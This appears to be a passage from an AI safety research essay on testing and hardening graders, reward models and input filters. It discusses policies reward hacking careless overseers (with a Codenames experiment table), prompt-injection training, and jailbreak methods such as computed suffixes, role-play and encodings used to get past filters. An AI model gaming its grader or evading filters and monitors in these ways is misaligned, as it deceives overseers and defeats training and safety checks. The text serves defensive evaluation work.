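A grader that withstands every input in a large set also withstands every reachable input in that set. Pierazzi and colleagues used this principle to prove a guarantee for malware classifiers. But a developer can train only on a sample of the possible attacks, so in practice the grader can't be made robust to the whole set. Whether training on the sample helps with reachable errors then depends on whether they have the same cause as the errors in the sample.

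The most encouraging evidence comes from Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with reward models. Their attacks relied on a second reward model, which ordinary training lacks, yet training the first reward model on these attacks kept ordinary training useful for longer. The errors that only a special search had exposed were therefore related to errors that ordinary training would have reached.

Other results show that the benefit can be narrow. The digit classifier that withstood small perturbations still failed on altered backgrounds, and Magika became robust only to attacks no larger than those it was trained on. Gemini's training on injections carried over to a new tool much better when the injections were random strings than when they were ordinary English.

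The Gemini result shows that a model can learn to disregard strange text without getting better at judging normal text. A grader whose only bad examples are gibberish could learn the same shortcut, so that it would reject a string of unrelated tokens but might still accept a fluent wrong answer. The evidence for this is only indirect, because Google did not train a model on random strings alone and then test it on prose.

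By contrast, neither the strings that Li and colleagues used nor empty responses contained a solution, so a judge can reject both by checking whether there is an answer to grade. Hardening a grader on unreachable inputs seems most likely to help when the grader must learn something about the task to reject them, and least likely when it can identify them by their strangeness alone.

A direct test would be to train two copies of a grader on equal numbers of adversarial examples, one on strings from a gradient-based search and the other on exploits from earlier policies. New policies would then train against each copy, and people would check the results. Until someone runs such a test on a strong reward model, developers have little reason to use most of a limited training budget on gradient-based strings. Extra examples can also do harm, as they did for Magika and the reward models of Bukharin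 and colleagues.

### Choosing test inputs for a grader

For a grader used in training, the relevant inputs are those that the policy will write at any point in the run. One way to test such a grader is to sample from the starting policy and count the exploits. If m samples contain none, the exploit rate is below about 3/m with 95 per cent confidence. A training run of M responses would contain fewer than one exploit on average if the rate were below 1/M, so the tester needs

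3/m ≤ 1/M, or m ≥ 3M.

A run of 512,000 responses would need a test of more than 1.5 million samples, three times as many as the run. Even that test would cover only the starting policy, and training may make exploits more common. It takes less compute to do a trial run against the grader and inspect what the policy writes, especially the highest-scoring responses and habits that spread quickly. One trial isn't enough, because chance affects what a policy finds. When Li and colleagues trained policies on GSM8K, three of ten runs collapsed. At that rate, a single trial would miss the problem 70 per cent of the time, and five trials would all miss it 17 per cent of the time.

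A tester can make trial runs more revealing by rewarding the policy for fooling the overseer that grades it. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* tried this on a simplified version of the party game Codenames. The policy gives a one-word clue, and a fixed program guesses words in order of their similarity to it. The true score is the number of good words guessed before the first bad one. In one experiment, the overseer ignored two of the four bad words. In some runs, the policy received an extra reward for clues that this overseer rated more highly than a careful one would. The paper also tested a best-of-N search in place of the trained policy.

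| Source of the clues | Extra reward for fooling the overseer | Overseer's average score | True average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | no | 4.22 | 2.78 |
| Trained model | yes | 4.00 | 1.73 |
| Best-of-N search | no | 4.16 | 2.16 |
| Best-of-N search | yes | 3.83 | 1.12 |

A model trained with a careful overseer reached 3.29. The extra reward cut the trained model's true score by more than a third but hardly changed the score from the careless overseer, so a developer who saw only that score would have missed most of the damage. When the team added a second model that pointed out bad words, the extra reward lowered the true score only from 2.95 to 2.87. This result is better evidence of sound oversight than a high score in ordinary training, because the extra reward encouraged the policy to find the remaining errors and it largely failed.

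Best-of-N exploited the overseer more than training did, perhaps because it could take advantage of random quirks in the guessing program. Such a search is a demanding test, so a grader that fails it may still be adequate for training. If failures appear under an artificial incentive, the tester also needs to remove the incentive and check whether ordinary training finds the same exploits.

A filter on user input needs different tests, because a user can paste in text that no policy would plausibly write. The tester should include suffixes computed on open models as well as rewording, role-play and encodings, and shouldn't exclude an attack just because a language model assigns it a low probability. The tester should count an attack as successful only if it passes the filter and also gets a harmful answer that the attacker can use, since a disguise may also keep the model behind the filter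 from understanding the request.

An exploit that works on one prompt in a thousand may do little harm in training if it stays that rare, but users can share a prompt that works, and thousands of people may copy it. Testers should therefore report the success rate of the best attack found within a realistic number of attempts, not the average over all attacks. This difference mattered in Google's tests of its perplexity filter. Testers also need a separate sample of ordinary traffic to measure false alarms, because a filter that blocks everything would pass every other test.

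The probability of the final string matters least when the grader faces a model that can run its own search. The tester should give an attacking agent the same tools, computation and information that the model would have, and tell it to attack the grader. This measures what the grader can withstand if the model becomes inclined to attack. Testers shouldn't wait to see whether an agent attacks without instructions, because that measures its inclination, which may change with further training or a different prompt.

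The tester should also run the strongest available search with full access to the grader. Past experience suggests the search will probably succeed, so the tester should measure how much access an attack needs. If a string computed on a public model also fools the private grader, keeping the grader's weights secret provides little protection. If the attack needs thousands of queries, limiting queries may be enough. Gleave and colleagues recommend giving the main model no way to query helpers that its training doesn't require.

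They also suggest combining several independent helpers of different kinds, but warn that one input can often fool more than one model. Three checks that each miss 10 per cent of exploits would together miss one in a thousand if their errors were independent, but one in ten if the same exploits fooled them all. The tester has to attack all the checks at once to find out which figure is closer to the truth.
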